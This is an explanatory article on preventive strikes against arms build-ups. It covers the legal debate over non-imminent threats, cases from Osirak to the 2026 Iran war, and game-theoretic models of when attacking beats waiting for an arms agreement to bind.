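# Preventive strikes during an arms build-up, before an agreement can bind

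## What is a preventive strike, and when does an agreement bind?

A preventive strike is an attack by one state on another that is not about to attack, made to stop it from becoming stronger later. It is usually considered during an arms build-up. One state, the builder, is acquiring a weapon or technology that will increase what it could win by fighting. Another, the threatened state, will be weaker once the build-up is complete, and must choose between attacking the programme now and living with the result. An agreement to limit the build-up could avoid both outcomes, but only if it becomes binding before the threatened state loses the chance to strike. Governments have faced this choice over nuclear reactors and enrichment plants, and some analysts now raise it about advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most mental work.

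### Preventive strikes and their neighbours

A preventive strike is meant to stop a shift in the balance of power that may be years away. Israel carried out a textbook example on 7 June 1981, when its aircraft bombed the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq. Iraq had no nuclear weapon, and Israel wanted to make sure that it never got one. A state in this position would have the same reason to strike even if it were sure that its rival had no plans to attack that year. A preemptive strike, by contrast, is aimed at an enemy that is about to attack. Deeks (2015) notes in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* that a number of scholars treat Israel's attack on Egypt's air force in June 1967 as the classic case, because Egypt had massed troops on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran.

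Lawyers use these words a little differently from political scientists. Deeks uses "anticipatory" self-defence for action against an imminent attack and "pre-emptive" self-defence for action against a course of events that will soon turn into one. "Preventive" self-defence is action against a serious future threat when nobody can tell when or where the attack would come. The political scientists' "preemptive strike" is therefore closest to her "anticipatory" self-defence.

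A preventive strike targets only the arms build-up, while a full preventive war targets the rival's forces or government so that the build-up cannot resume. The 2026 war against Iran is a possible example of a full preventive war. The United States and Israel opened it on 28 February with nearly nine hundred strikes in twelve hours (Khachatryan 2026, *The Best Available Self-Defense*) and killed the Supreme Leader and much of the senior military command. American officials gave Iran's nuclear programme as the justification, so the war counts as preventive to the extent that one believes them.

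Covert sabotage has the same purpose as a preventive strike, but the attacker conceals its role. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it. Secrecy makes it easier for the builder not to retaliate, but sabotage usually only delays the build-up.

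### The law on threats that are not imminent

Most states and international lawyers hold that force against a threat that is not imminent is unlawful unless the UN Security Council has authorised it. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state, and Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments read this as allowing a state to strike first when an attack is imminent, but few go further. In *Present Problems of the Use of Armed Force in International Law* (2007), the Institut de Droit International, an association of international lawyers, found no legal basis for preventive self-defence and said that only the Council may decide to use force against a mere threat. A panel convened by the UN Secretary-General took a similar position in the United Nations report *A more secure world* (2004). It said that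 a state may act alone if the attack is imminent, no other means would deflect it and the action is proportionate, but that a state with good evidence of a more distant danger should take it to the Council.

The dispute is over how broadly to interpret "imminent". States share no definition of the word, as O'Meara (2022) points out in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*. One school, which Deeks describes, would let a state act in its last window of opportunity to defend itself, provided the other side has both the intent and the capacity to attack. This comes close to the reasoning behind a preventive strike, because it depends on when the chance to act runs out rather than when the attack will come. However, the intent requirement rules out striking a rival merely because it is growing stronger. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic considered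 this wider reading in connection with the 2026 attack on Iran. According to Middle East Eye, the attack appeared unlawful even under this reading, because nobody had demonstrated an Iranian intent to strike.

The United States is a partial exception. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, it claimed a right to act even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain, and commentators often read this as an endorsement of preventive self-defence. *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (Just Security, 2026) argues, however, that the American government has never adopted the theory as law, and that it based the 2003 invasion of Iraq on Iraq's breach of a Council ceasefire resolution. In its letter to the Council about the 2026 war, described in *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC* (McBrien, 2026), the United States again claimed self-defence, on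 its own behalf and Israel's.

Other states have reacted very unevenly to breaches of the rule. All members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487* (1981), which strongly condemned the Osirak attack. When Israel bombed a nearly complete reactor in Syria in 2007, hardly any government objected. Syria had built its reactor in secret with North Korean help, while Iraq had let inspectors in, but Deeks doubts that these differences fully explain the contrast. She thinks views may be shifting on cases involving weapons of mass destruction, but adds that a single case cannot prove it. In March 2026 the Council demanded that Iran stop attacking its neighbours but did not mention the opening strikes. Khachatryan attributes this omission to the American veto, not to any finding that the strikes were lawful. A government weighing a preventive strike will probably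 treat illegality as a drawback, but sometimes only a minor one.

### Why a settlement should exist

Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist explanations for war* argued that, under very broad conditions, there is some settlement that both sides would prefer to a risky and costly fight. A quarrel or a difference in strength is therefore not enough to explain a war. One also has to explain why the two sides did not reach such a settlement.

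The arithmetic is short, and Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, derives it step by step. Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory. War is a gamble in which the winner takes everything, and both sides pay for fighting whoever wins. Suppose that A has a 60% chance of winning and that war would cost each side 10% of the prize. Then:

- A expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war.
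- B expects 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.3 from war.

A will accept any peaceful division that gives it at least 0.5 of the prize. B will accept any division that leaves it at least 0.3, so it can let A have as much as 0.7. Both sides therefore prefer any division in the bargaining range, where A gets between 0.5 and 0.7, to fighting. In general, if p is A's chance of winning and c(A) and c(B) are each side's costs of war, the range runs from p − c(A) to p + c(B). Its width is the sum of the two costs, whatever the odds. Here that sum is 0.2, the share of the prize that war would destroy, and the divisions in the range are the ways to split that share.

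The result holds even if the starting division is unfair. Suppose A now holds 80%. B has 20% and expects 30% from war, so B would fight. But A expects only 50% from war and would rather give B 10 or 15 percentage points than fight, so the border moves without a war. Both sides can't be dissatisfied at once, because the shares they expect from war add up to only 80%. Even a state that is certain to lose has a little leverage. If p = 1 and the costs are the same, A expects 90% from war, so B may be able to keep as much as 10%.

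The range depends on p, and an arms build-up changes p. This is a power shift, a change in what each side could win by fighting and therefore in what it can demand in peace. Slantchev gives three reasons why states might fail to settle within the range. They may disagree about the odds. One side may fear that the other will grow stronger and reopen the deal, which is the commitment problem. Or an armed peace may cost so much to maintain that war looks cheaper in the long run. Fearon accepts essentially the first two. Both also set aside leaders who would gain from a war while others bear the losses, although Fearon regards such cases as very important in practice. The model explains what a state with a single set of interests would do, but real governments often lack one.

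### When an agreement binds

A settlement inside the range removes the motive for a strike only once the threatened state can rely on it, which happens late in the process. An arms agreement typically passes through six steps.

1. Leaders announce a deal. They can still back out, at the price of some embarrassment.
2. Their governments sign a text. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a signatory must not defeat the purpose of a treaty while it decides whether to ratify, but it need not yet keep to the limits.
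3. Each state ratifies, that is, gives its formal consent, commonly after a vote in its legislature. This can fail. The United States signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear arms with the Soviet Union in 1979 and never ratified it.
4. The treaty enters into force once the required parties have ratified, and the limits become legal duties.
5. The builder makes its first declarations, listing its sites, stocks and equipment.
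6. Inspectors start work. They check the declarations on the ground and look for anything that the builder left out.

A builder that means to cheat can take the first five steps, and has good reason to, because refusing would reveal its intent. Ratification may carry political risk at home, so it has some value as a signal. Still, a threatened state learns little about whether a rival will comply by watching it sign, ratify and declare. Inspections are the first step at which honest and dishonest builders begin to look different, and the first to give the threatened state evidence beyond the builder's own statements.

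The binding date is the date from which the limits are in force and the threatened state would detect a violation in time to respond. Suppose the builder could carry out a breakout, a rapid or secret advance past the agreed limits, in four months. If inspectors would need six months to notice, the treaty does not bind even though it is in force. If they would notice after one month, the threatened state has a response window of three months to act before the breakout becomes decisive.

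Working inspections can begin long after an agreement is signed, and the agreement may collapse before then. The memorandum that the American and Iranian presidents signed on 17 June 2026 lasted twenty days. On 7 July, by Khachatryan's account, Iranian forces struck three tankers, and the United States bombed Iran the same night and declared the ceasefire over. The memorandum came in the middle of a war, which makes it a hard case, but a threatened state has to plan for such cases. Khachatryan also raises a legal difficulty with agreements made under military pressure. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids a treaty that one party has obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force, so a builder that signs because it fears a preventive strike may later have grounds to call the treaty void.

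Working inspections are necessary to assure a threatened state, but they may not be enough, because the state must also think the limits are tight enough. Before Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The Security Council noted in its resolution on the attack that the agency had vouched for their satisfactory application. Inspectors can report whether a state is keeping the rules today, but Israel worried about what Iraq would later do with a reactor the rules permitted.

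A strike can also delay the date when an agreement can bind. The attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 cut off the IAEA's access, and *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Opinio Juris, 2025) reported that the agency could no longer account for about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The first step in any later agreement would have to be finding that uranium.

### Four dates

Whether a build-up creates a dangerous period depends on the order of four dates. Discovery is when the threatened state learns of the build-up. The strike deadline is the last date on which an attack would set the build-up back enough to justify it. Completion is when the builder has the capability. The binding date is when an agreement can first bind. The strike deadline usually comes before completion, because a builder close to finishing may already have moved its equipment out of reach or gained the means to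 retaliate.

The window of danger runs from discovery until the strike deadline or the binding date, whichever comes first. The months below are invented and are counted from discovery.

| Order of dates | Window of danger | Position of the threatened state |
|---|---|---|
| Binding date before discovery | None | Learns of a violation in time and uses its response window |
| Discovery 0, binding date 12, strike deadline 18, completion 24 | 12 months | Can wait for the agreement and still has six months to strike if it fails |
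| Discovery 0, strike deadline 18, binding date 22, completion 24 | 18 months | Must decide at month 18, four months before it has any assurance |
| Discovery 0, strike deadline 18, completion 24, binding date 30 | 18 months | Must decide at month 18, and the limits would arrive after the builder has finished |
| Strike deadline before discovery | None | Has lost the chance to strike usefully and must bargain with a stronger rival |

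The second and third rows differ only in their binding dates, which are ten months apart. In the second, the threatened state risks little by waiting, because it can still strike after it learns whether the inspections work. In the third, it would lose that option before finding out, so waiting requires it to trust that they will. A seven-month delay in setting up inspections would be enough to turn the safer order of events into the more dangerous one.

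No government knows these dates in advance. The threatened state has to estimate the strike deadline and the completion date, and the builder, which knows its programme better, has reasons to mislead it about both. Although the last row has no window, a state that discovers one build-up too late may be quicker to strike at the next.

The deadline may not depend on the build-up. Shortly before the 2026 attack, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Iran was not enriching uranium at the time. Just Security, which quotes him, adds that the attack was reportedly timed to take an opportunity to kill the Supreme Leader. If so, the attackers felt they had to act by a certain date because of the Supreme Leader's movements, not the state of Iran's centrifuges, and faster inspections would not have changed that date.

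## When does a rival's build-up make attacking better than waiting?

Suppose the four dates fall so that a threatened state has to choose whether to attack before any agreement can bind. Attacking can then be its better option, even though peace would leave both sides better off than war and both governments may know it. Political scientists have worked out fairly precisely when this happens. It depends on how far the state's chances of winning will fall, how much a war would destroy, how heavily the state weighs the future, and how well it can observe the rival's build-up.

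### A promise the builder will want to break

Suppose the threatened state has a 70% chance of winning a war today, and each side's losses from fighting would equal 10% of the prize. The threatened state then expects 60% of the prize from war and the builder expects 20%, so both would prefer a permanent split of 70 to 30. Then the builder completes a weapons programme that cuts the threatened state's chance of winning to 30%. The builder now expects 60% from war, so it has no reason to keep accepting 30%. It will demand more, and the threatened state will probably give way because it now expects only 20% from war. If the threatened state foresees this, it has little reason to trust the builder's promise to respect the split, even if the promise is sincere today.

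Fearon treats preventive war as a commitment problem of this kind. Unlike in the usual picture of such wars, the two states in his model agree on who would probably win, now and later, they understand each other's motives, and neither is bent on conquest. The threatened state fears the peace it would have to accept from a stronger rival. Fearon illustrates this with the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, even if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, but controlling that much oil would have given it a great deal of leverage over the oil-dependent US economy.

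The threatened state also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, the builder would gain no bargaining advantage from its new weapons, and the threatened state would not need to strike now. But once the builder has those weapons, fighting would be worse for the threatened state than accepting the terms, so its threat is hard to believe.

The builder could also escape the problem by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon reads the old European practice of "compensation" this way. When a state gained territory, other powers expected it to allow them matching gains, which reduced their reason to attack it. Territory is fairly easy to hand over, but it is less clear what a state could transfer to offset a weapons programme, other than the programme itself.

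### The attack condition

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general answer to how large the shift in power must be before attacking is better than waiting. The answer is easiest to follow in a repeated game.

In each period the two states divide a prize worth 1. Either can go to war, and the winner takes the whole prize in every period from then on. The threatened state's chance of winning is p now and p′ from the next period onwards. War costs the threatened state c(T) per period and the builder c(B). The weight on the future, δ, lies between 0 and 1, and a gain next period is worth δ times the same gain today. All payoffs below are per-period averages that use this weighting, so a state that held the whole prize for ever would get 1.

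1. If the threatened state attacks now, it expects p − c(T).
2. If it waits, the most the builder can give it in the current period is the whole prize. A single period has a weight of 1 − δ in the average, so this concession is worth 1 − δ.
3. From the next period on, the builder could get 1 − p′ − c(B) by fighting, and it will never settle for less. That leaves the threatened state with at most p′ + c(B), and these later periods have a combined weight of δ.
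4. The threatened state therefore attacks if p − c(T) > (1 − δ) + δ(p′ + c(B)).

The right-hand side is the best offer the builder can credibly make. The builder can promise more, but it would later prefer war to keeping the promise. Powell states the same result in terms of power, with war following when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides would save by not fighting.

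With δ = 0.9, p = 0.7 and both costs at 0.1, attacking is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and waiting is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9(p′ + 0.1). Attacking is therefore better if p′ is below about 0.46. A threatened state should wait if it expects its chance of winning to fall from 70% to 50%, but should attack if it expects a fall to 30%, because waiting would then be worth at most 0.46, compared with 0.6 for attacking.

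The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Attack if the later chance of winning is below | Fall needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 24 points |
| Less patient states (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 30 points |
| Extremely patient states (δ close to 1) | 50% | 20 points |
| Cheaper war (costs of 0.05 each) | 56% | 14 points |
| Costlier war (costs of 0.2 each) | 24% | 46 points |
| Stronger threatened state (p = 0.9) | 68% | 22 points |
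| Weaker threatened state (p = 0.5) | 23% | 27 points |

The cost of war matters most. Halving it nearly halves the shift in power that the threatened state will tolerate. Patience makes war likelier in this game, although it usually helps rivals cooperate, because the builder can compensate the threatened state only today, while that state's losses all come later. When the future counts almost as much as the present, the threatened state attacks if the fall in its chance of winning exceeds the two states' combined costs of war.

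The condition also assumes that bargaining after the shift will favour the threatened state, letting it keep everything the two sides save by not fighting. In Fearon's version, the builder makes the demands and takes that saving, so the threatened state ends up with only p′ − c(T). With the same numbers, it would attack if p′ fell below 66%, a drop of less than five points. No offer can prevent war if the threatened state expects its chances to fall below 46%, and no attack makes sense if it expects them to stay above 66%. Between those values, the decision depends on who will have more bargaining power after the shift, which neither government can easily know in advance.

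Powell shows that the same arithmetic applies to preemptive strikes. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which works like a sudden shift in power. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, no division is stable once striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Fearon doubts that many real cases are that extreme. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, but they had been at peace for years with the same weapons. Fearon thinks such advantages mostly shrink the range of workable deals and make other causes of war more dangerous.

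States can also bargain over a source of power itself, such as a strategic hill or, by extension, the size of a permitted weapons programme. In a later model by Fearon, which Powell describes, the builder pushes forward gradually and the two sides never fight if each concession adds only a little to the builder's strength. They fight only if some concession causes a large jump in that strength. In Powell's version, with war again destroying a fifth of the prize, the concession must raise the builder's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. Powell considers so large a jump implausible for most territory. A weapons programme may be different if its last stage adds far more strength than the earlier ones.

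### Slow shifts and uncertain ones

Krainin (2017) argued in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* that slow shifts can also cause war if they persist. The condition above compares only one period with the next, but the threatened state can look further ahead. If it compares attacking now with its position n periods from now, it should attack when p − c(T) > (1 − δⁿ) + δⁿ(pₙ + c(B)), where pₙ is its chance of winning at that later date.

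Suppose the threatened state's chance of winning falls by five points a year, from 70% to 20% over ten years, with costs of 0.1 as before. Let δ be 0.98, so that the state cares a great deal about the future. Attacking now is worth 0.6. Once the whole decade's decline is counted, waiting is worth less, averaging only about 0.43 even if the builder hands over the entire prize for ten years. Comparing one year at a time misses this, because waiting could then be worth as much as 0.76. Taking the first year's concessions and attacking afterwards is also worse than attacking now, since it would bring the state only 0.56.

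With δ at 0.9, however, the same ten-year decline gives no reason to attack. Slow build-ups are therefore dangerous mainly between governments that plan decades ahead. It is doubtful that real governments do so, particularly where leaders face an election every four or five years, though the officials who advise them may look further ahead.

Real weapons programmes also fail or run late. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, studied new military technologies that a state may fail to acquire, and found that war becomes more likely as the expected shift in power becomes larger, more probable and more durable. A threatened state that could still strike later has some reason to wait and see whether the programme succeeds.

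A small extension of the example shows how strong that reason is. Suppose the builder has a fixed chance of success in each period, and success would cut the threatened state's chance of winning from 70% to 30%. If the programme fails this period, the threatened state can still attack in the next on the same terms. It should then wait if the chance of success is below about 22% per period and attack immediately if it is higher, even when the programme is more likely to fail than succeed in the coming period.

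Bas and Coe also considered rivals that both lack the technology. Rivals that expect a war as soon as one of them acquires it are more likely to fight before then, because a peace that only postpones war saves much less of the costs of war than a lasting peace. In the example, if the builder's success would lead to war anyway, the threatened state would expect 0.2 after a success instead of 0.4, and the chance of success at which it should attack would fall from 22% to 11%. A general belief that conflict is inevitable can therefore be part of the reason for starting one early, even if the weapons have not changed.

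### When the builder decides whether to arm

In the models so far, the builder grows stronger whatever anyone does, as a country might through economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014) object in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power result from deliberate military investment. A government deciding whether to arm will consider how its rival would respond.

Their basic game has two periods and four steps.

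1. The builder decides in private whether to pay for new arms, which will be ready in the second period.
2. The threatened state may find out. If the builder is arming, the threatened state detects it with some probability. If the builder is not arming, there is nothing to detect, and the model allows no false alarms.
3. The threatened state either proposes a division of the prize or attacks. An attack stops the programme but destroys part of the prize.
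4. In the second period the two sides divide the prize according to whatever arms the builder now has.

In the running example, the builder can expect 0.2 from war without the new arms and 0.6 with them, so arming would let it demand 0.4 more in the second period. Discounted by δ = 0.9, that gain is worth 0.36. An attack in the first period destroys 0.2. We also assume that arming costs the builder 0.15.

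If the threatened state is certain to detect a build-up, it would respond by attacking, because it would lose 0.36 by letting the programme finish and only 0.2 by attacking. The builder knows this. It would lose 0.15 by arming and gain nothing, so it does not arm, and the threatened state has no reason to strike. The threat of a preventive strike is enough to keep the peace. In the earlier result, the same fall from 70% to 30% made war unavoidable. The only difference here is that the builder can choose not to arm.

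Secrecy changes the calculation, because a builder that escapes detection can present the finished weapons as an accomplished fact. By then a strike is useless, and the threatened state has to accept worse terms. Arming pays when

(1 − chance of detection) × discounted gain from being armed > cost of arming.

This assumes that the threatened state strikes only when it has proof. In the example, (1 − chance of detection) × 0.36 exceeds 0.15 if the threatened state would detect fewer than about 58% of secret programmes. Below that level, the builder would have reason to arm if the threatened state waited for proof. The threatened state might therefore attack without proof, and some of those attacks would hit a builder that had no secret programme.

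### Why some strikes hit a state that is not arming

In equilibrium, neither side can be predictable. The builder arms some of the time, and the threatened state, when it has seen no sign of arming, attacks some of the time. If the builder always armed, the threatened state would always attack, which would make arming pointless. But the threatened state would never attack a builder that never armed, and the builder would then be tempted to arm in secret.

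The figures below come from putting the example's invented numbers into the formulas in Debs and Monteiro's online appendix.

| Chance of detecting a secret programme | Builder arms | Threatened state attacks after seeing nothing | Overall chance of an attack | Share of attacks on a builder that was not arming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 58% | 58% | 44% |
| 20% | 61% | 48% | 54% | 34% |
| 50% | 71% | 17% | 46% | 10% |
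| 60% or more | Never | Never | 0% | None |

Debs and Monteiro prove in general that better detection makes attacks rarer, and mistaken attacks rarer still. Raising the chance of detection from zero to 50% reduces the risk of an attack only from 58% to 46%, but raising it to 60% eliminates the risk because the builder no longer finds a build-up worth trying. Real governments would not respond to a precise threshold, so the sudden drop to zero is partly a product of the assumptions. Still, the pattern suggests that moderately good intelligence may bring only a modest gain in safety.

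Oddly, the builder also arms more often as detection improves, until the threshold at which it stops altogether. This is because a threatened state with better intelligence is more reassured when it finds no evidence of a build-up, and the builder can exploit that reassurance.

The threatened state will consider attacking once it believes its expected loss from waiting is at least as large as its loss from war, even if it is far from certain that the builder is arming. Here it would lose 0.2 from war and 0.36 from a completed programme, so it will consider attacking once it thinks the chance that the builder is arming has reached 56%. If it would lose only 0.05 from war, a 14% chance would be enough. Powerful states that expect to defeat weak ones with small losses may therefore act on fairly slight suspicions.

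More effective strikes have a similar effect. In a longer version of the game, Debs and Monteiro measure a strike's effectiveness by the number of periods for which it prevents the builder from arming. A strike that prevents arming for twenty years is more attractive than one that prevents it for two, so the threatened state needs less suspicion to justify it. Builders respond by arming less often. The threatened state still has to attack just as often when it sees no sign of arming, because only the risk of such an attack discourages secret programmes. Since fewer builders are arming, more of those attacks hit builders that are not. The overall chance of an attack falls, but mistaken attacks become more common, both in absolute terms and as a share of all attacks. More effective strikes also widen the range of situations in which an attack can happen.

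A threatened state could instead offer the builder a larger share of the prize in every period in return for staying unarmed. In the longer game, this can keep the peace if the concessions cost less than war, with the cost of war averaged over the years of safety it brings. Peace is harder to keep this way when a strike would be effective, because the strike would keep the builder disarmed for many years without any concessions. According to Debs and Monteiro, such a deal can fail even between very patient states.

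### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro use the American invasion of Iraq as their example. In their account, American leaders expected the war to do little harm compared with what an Iraqi nuclear weapon could do, and could not be confident of detecting a secret programme before it was complete. A government in that position might rationally attack without conclusive evidence and turn out to be wrong. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States and its allies set up to search for the weapons, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and held no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

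Debs and Monteiro summarised this argument in a guest post on The Duck of Minerva, a political science blog. The blog then published a response by the political scientist David Lake, who had already examined the same war in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010). Lake accepted that the American government had no faith in any Iraqi promise to stay disarmed, so a commitment problem contributed to the war. But he thought the mistakes on both sides were too persistent to result from a shortage of information alone. Leaders in Washington and Baghdad held on to their beliefs and disregarded evidence against them. American officials also made little effort to estimate what it would cost to govern Iraq after winning.

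On Debs and Monteiro's account, better information about Iraq's programmes would have made the war less likely, but on Lake's, the American government might have ignored it.

Events just before the invasion give Lake some support. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that three months of intrusive inspections had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The invasion began within two weeks. A defender of the rational account could reply that three months is a short time and that Iraq might have hidden a programme or started one after the inspectors left. That reply is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if American officials had lowered their estimates at all as the inspectors kept finding nothing.

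Debs and Monteiro's model also assumes that evidence of arming is never a false alarm, which fits Iraq badly. American officials believed they had such evidence, including aluminium tubes they thought were parts for uranium centrifuges. Experts at the US Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were more likely meant for rockets. The invasion was therefore at least partly a response to bad evidence, which is a different problem from attacking without seeing any evidence of arming.

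False alarms would also weaken deterrence. A builder has reason to stay unarmed only if doing so makes an attack much less likely. If the threatened state often mistakes innocent purchases for a weapons programme, it may attack an unarmed builder too, so the builder gains less by holding back. Iraq shows that a government can attack a country that is not arming. Debs and Monteiro explain how such an attack could be rational, but the case does not establish that their explanation is correct.

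### Where the premises break down

The attack condition assumes that war settles the division for good, but few limited strikes do. A bombed programme can start again, perhaps underground, and the threatened state may then face the same decision with worse intelligence. A strike that only delays the shift can still be rational. In the example, a one-period delay saves the threatened state 0.36, more than the 0.2 that an attack destroys in Debs and Monteiro's game. But a government overstates the case for an air raid if it weighs the losses from the raid against the benefits of a permanent victory.

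In most of these models, peace costs nothing. Powell points out that a state may have to spend heavily in every period to deter its rival, and that winning a war could end the expense. Suppose a threatened state holds 70% of the prize but must spend 15% of the prize on deterrence for ever. It keeps 55%, less than the 60% it expects from war, so it would attack even if the balance of power were never going to change. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might push the United States into war or some form of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the government would have to consider starting the war at the most favourable moment. Eisenhower was concerned that the country could not afford deterrence for ever, though Powell observes that he seems to have believed it would work.

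Powell also drops the assumption that a state has a single set of interests, and sketches what can happen when a ruling faction cares about staying in power. Suppose, using invented figures, that war destroys a fifth of the prize and the state has a 70% chance of winning. The ruling faction has a 50% chance of keeping power if it settles and a 90% chance if it fights and wins, and whichever faction is out of power receives a fifth of what the state has. The ruling faction would then prefer peace only if the state got more than about 83% of the prize, but the other state would fight rather than concede more than 76%. The two go to war although neither is growing stronger, and a treaty limiting arms would not remove the cause.

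The argument also assumes that both sides know the odds, or at least revise their estimates sensibly. Fearon questioned this in 1995. If governments learned about each other's strength during a crisis, leaders who faced a firm rival should conclude that their own chances of winning were worse than they had thought. He knew of no clear example of this, although leaders often revise their views of how willing a rival is to fight.

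Learning more about a rival does not always make a government more peaceful. In Powell's example of Britain in the late 1930s, uncertainty about Hitler's aims at first encouraged British leaders to make concessions. As the uncertainty shrank, they became convinced that they were dealing with someone they were not willing to satisfy. Learning what a rival wants may therefore confirm the case for a strike, even though better information about its capabilities may prevent a mistaken one.

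Fearon's discussion of 1914 suggests a more modest role for this mechanism. German leaders feared Russia's growing military power, which would have let it press Austria-Hungary harder in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody would have believed it would keep the promise once it had rearmed. Even so, German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia without fighting. Fearon concludes that fear of Russia's growth did not produce the war by itself but made the German government much more willing to risk it.

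## How do negotiations change the case for striking?

The attack condition compares a war today with the best terms that a stronger builder would later honour. It leaves out talks on limiting the build-up, which could spare the threatened state both the war and the decline. But talks take months or years, and unless the builder stops work in the meantime, the strike deadline gets closer. How much this delay matters depends on whether the threatened state will know the result of the talks while it can still strike.

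### Talks that end before the strike deadline

In the running example (a fall from 70% to 30%, war costs of 0.1 each and δ = 0.9), attacking is worth 0.6, and waiting without an agreement is worth at most 0.46.

Suppose that talks will take one period and that a strike would work just as well at the end of it. If the talks fail, the threatened state attacks then and gets the same 0.6 from that point on. If the builder hands over the whole prize during the talks, which is worth 0.1, waiting is worth at least 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. That is more than the 0.6 from attacking now, even if the talks are certain to fail. The result changes little if the builder hands over less, because the threatened state loses nothing by waiting as long as it holds at least 60% of the prize in the meantime.

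In practice, a strike often gets harder during negotiations. Suppose the builder uses the time to move equipment into tunnels, which cuts the threatened state's chance of winning to 60% whether or not the talks succeed. An attack after failed talks is then worth 0.5, and an agreement is worth at most 0.7. Talking first is better only if the talks have more than about a 28% chance of success.

Early talks may also take up time in which the threatened state would not have attacked anyway. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that is developing nuclear weapons while a threatened state observes its progress imperfectly. Without a deal, the threatened state attacks only when success seems imminent. In the model, it sometimes fails to realise how close the builder is, and the builder finishes before it attacks.

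### Talks that end too late

Suppose the strike deadline falls before the binding date, so the threatened state has to decide before it knows whether the talks will work. Let q be the chance that an agreement binds before the builder finishes and then holds the balance of power at p. The value of attacking and the most the builder can concede in the current period are the same as before, and only the later periods change.

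1. If the agreement binds, the threatened state can keep up to p + c(B), or 0.8, in every later period.
2. If the agreement fails, it can keep at most p′ + c(B), or 0.4.
3. It therefore attacks if p − c(T) > (1 − δ) + δ[q(p + c(B)) + (1 − q)(p′ + c(B))].

With these numbers the right-hand side is 0.46 + 0.36q, so war is unavoidable if q is below about 0.39. This threshold is 0.14 divided by 0.36, where 0.14 is the gain from attacking rather than waiting when there is no hope of an agreement, and 0.36 is the amount a guaranteed agreement would add to the value of waiting.

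This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real dispute. Like the original condition, it assumes that an attack settles the dispute permanently and that the threatened state keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. It also assumes that an agreement never breaks down once it binds, and that if an agreement fails, the full shift in power goes ahead. Bas and Coe derive the same division for the period after the builder gets its weapons, but in their model the threatened state makes the offers. The table shows how the threshold moves when one assumption changes.

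| Change to the example | Attack if q is below |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Larger shift (later chance of winning 20%) | 51% |
| Smaller shift (later chance of winning 40%) | 19% |
| Cheaper war (costs of 0.05 each) | 65% |
| Costlier war (costs of 0.2 each) | Never attack |
| Loose limits (chance of winning slips to 60% under the agreement) | 52% |
| Builder concedes only 70% of the prize during the talks | 47% |
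| Builder makes the demands after the talks, whatever their result | 89% |

The 89% figure is a reason not to read too much into the 39% figure. A government that expects the builder to dictate terms later would need to be almost sure of an agreement before giving up the chance to strike.

A later binding date lowers q because the builder has more time to finish first. Suppose the strike deadline is month 18 and the builder will finish in month 24. There is a 70% chance that the two sides conclude a deal and the builder keeps to it. The limits are equally likely to take effect at any time from three months before the expected date to three months after it.

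| Expected binding date | Chance that the limits arrive before completion | q | Better choice at month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 21 | 100% | 70% | Wait |
| Month 23 | 67% | 47% | Wait |
| Month 24 | 50% | 35% | Attack |
| Month 25 | 33% | 23% | Attack |
| Month 27 | 0% | 0% | Attack |

Here, if the expected binding date slips by one month, from month 23 to month 24, waiting becomes the worse choice, although neither side has changed its intentions. A faster build-up has the same effect. If the builder moves completion forward from month 24 to month 22 while the expected binding date is month 23, q falls from 47% to 23%. An interim freeze would strengthen the case for waiting by pausing the build-up during negotiations.

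The threatened state's decision depends on its own estimate of q. A builder may know that it would comply but be unable to prove it by month 18, so some of the wars in this example would be fought against builders that would have kept the agreement.

### Why deals tend to come late

An agreement that lasts may also be slow to negotiate. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998) starts from the familiar idea that states cheat less when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a victim can retaliate later. Fearon adds that the same long future gives each side more reason to hold out for good terms, since it will have to live with them for longer. The long future that would make the builder keep an agreement may therefore also delay the signing past the threatened state's deadline for striking.

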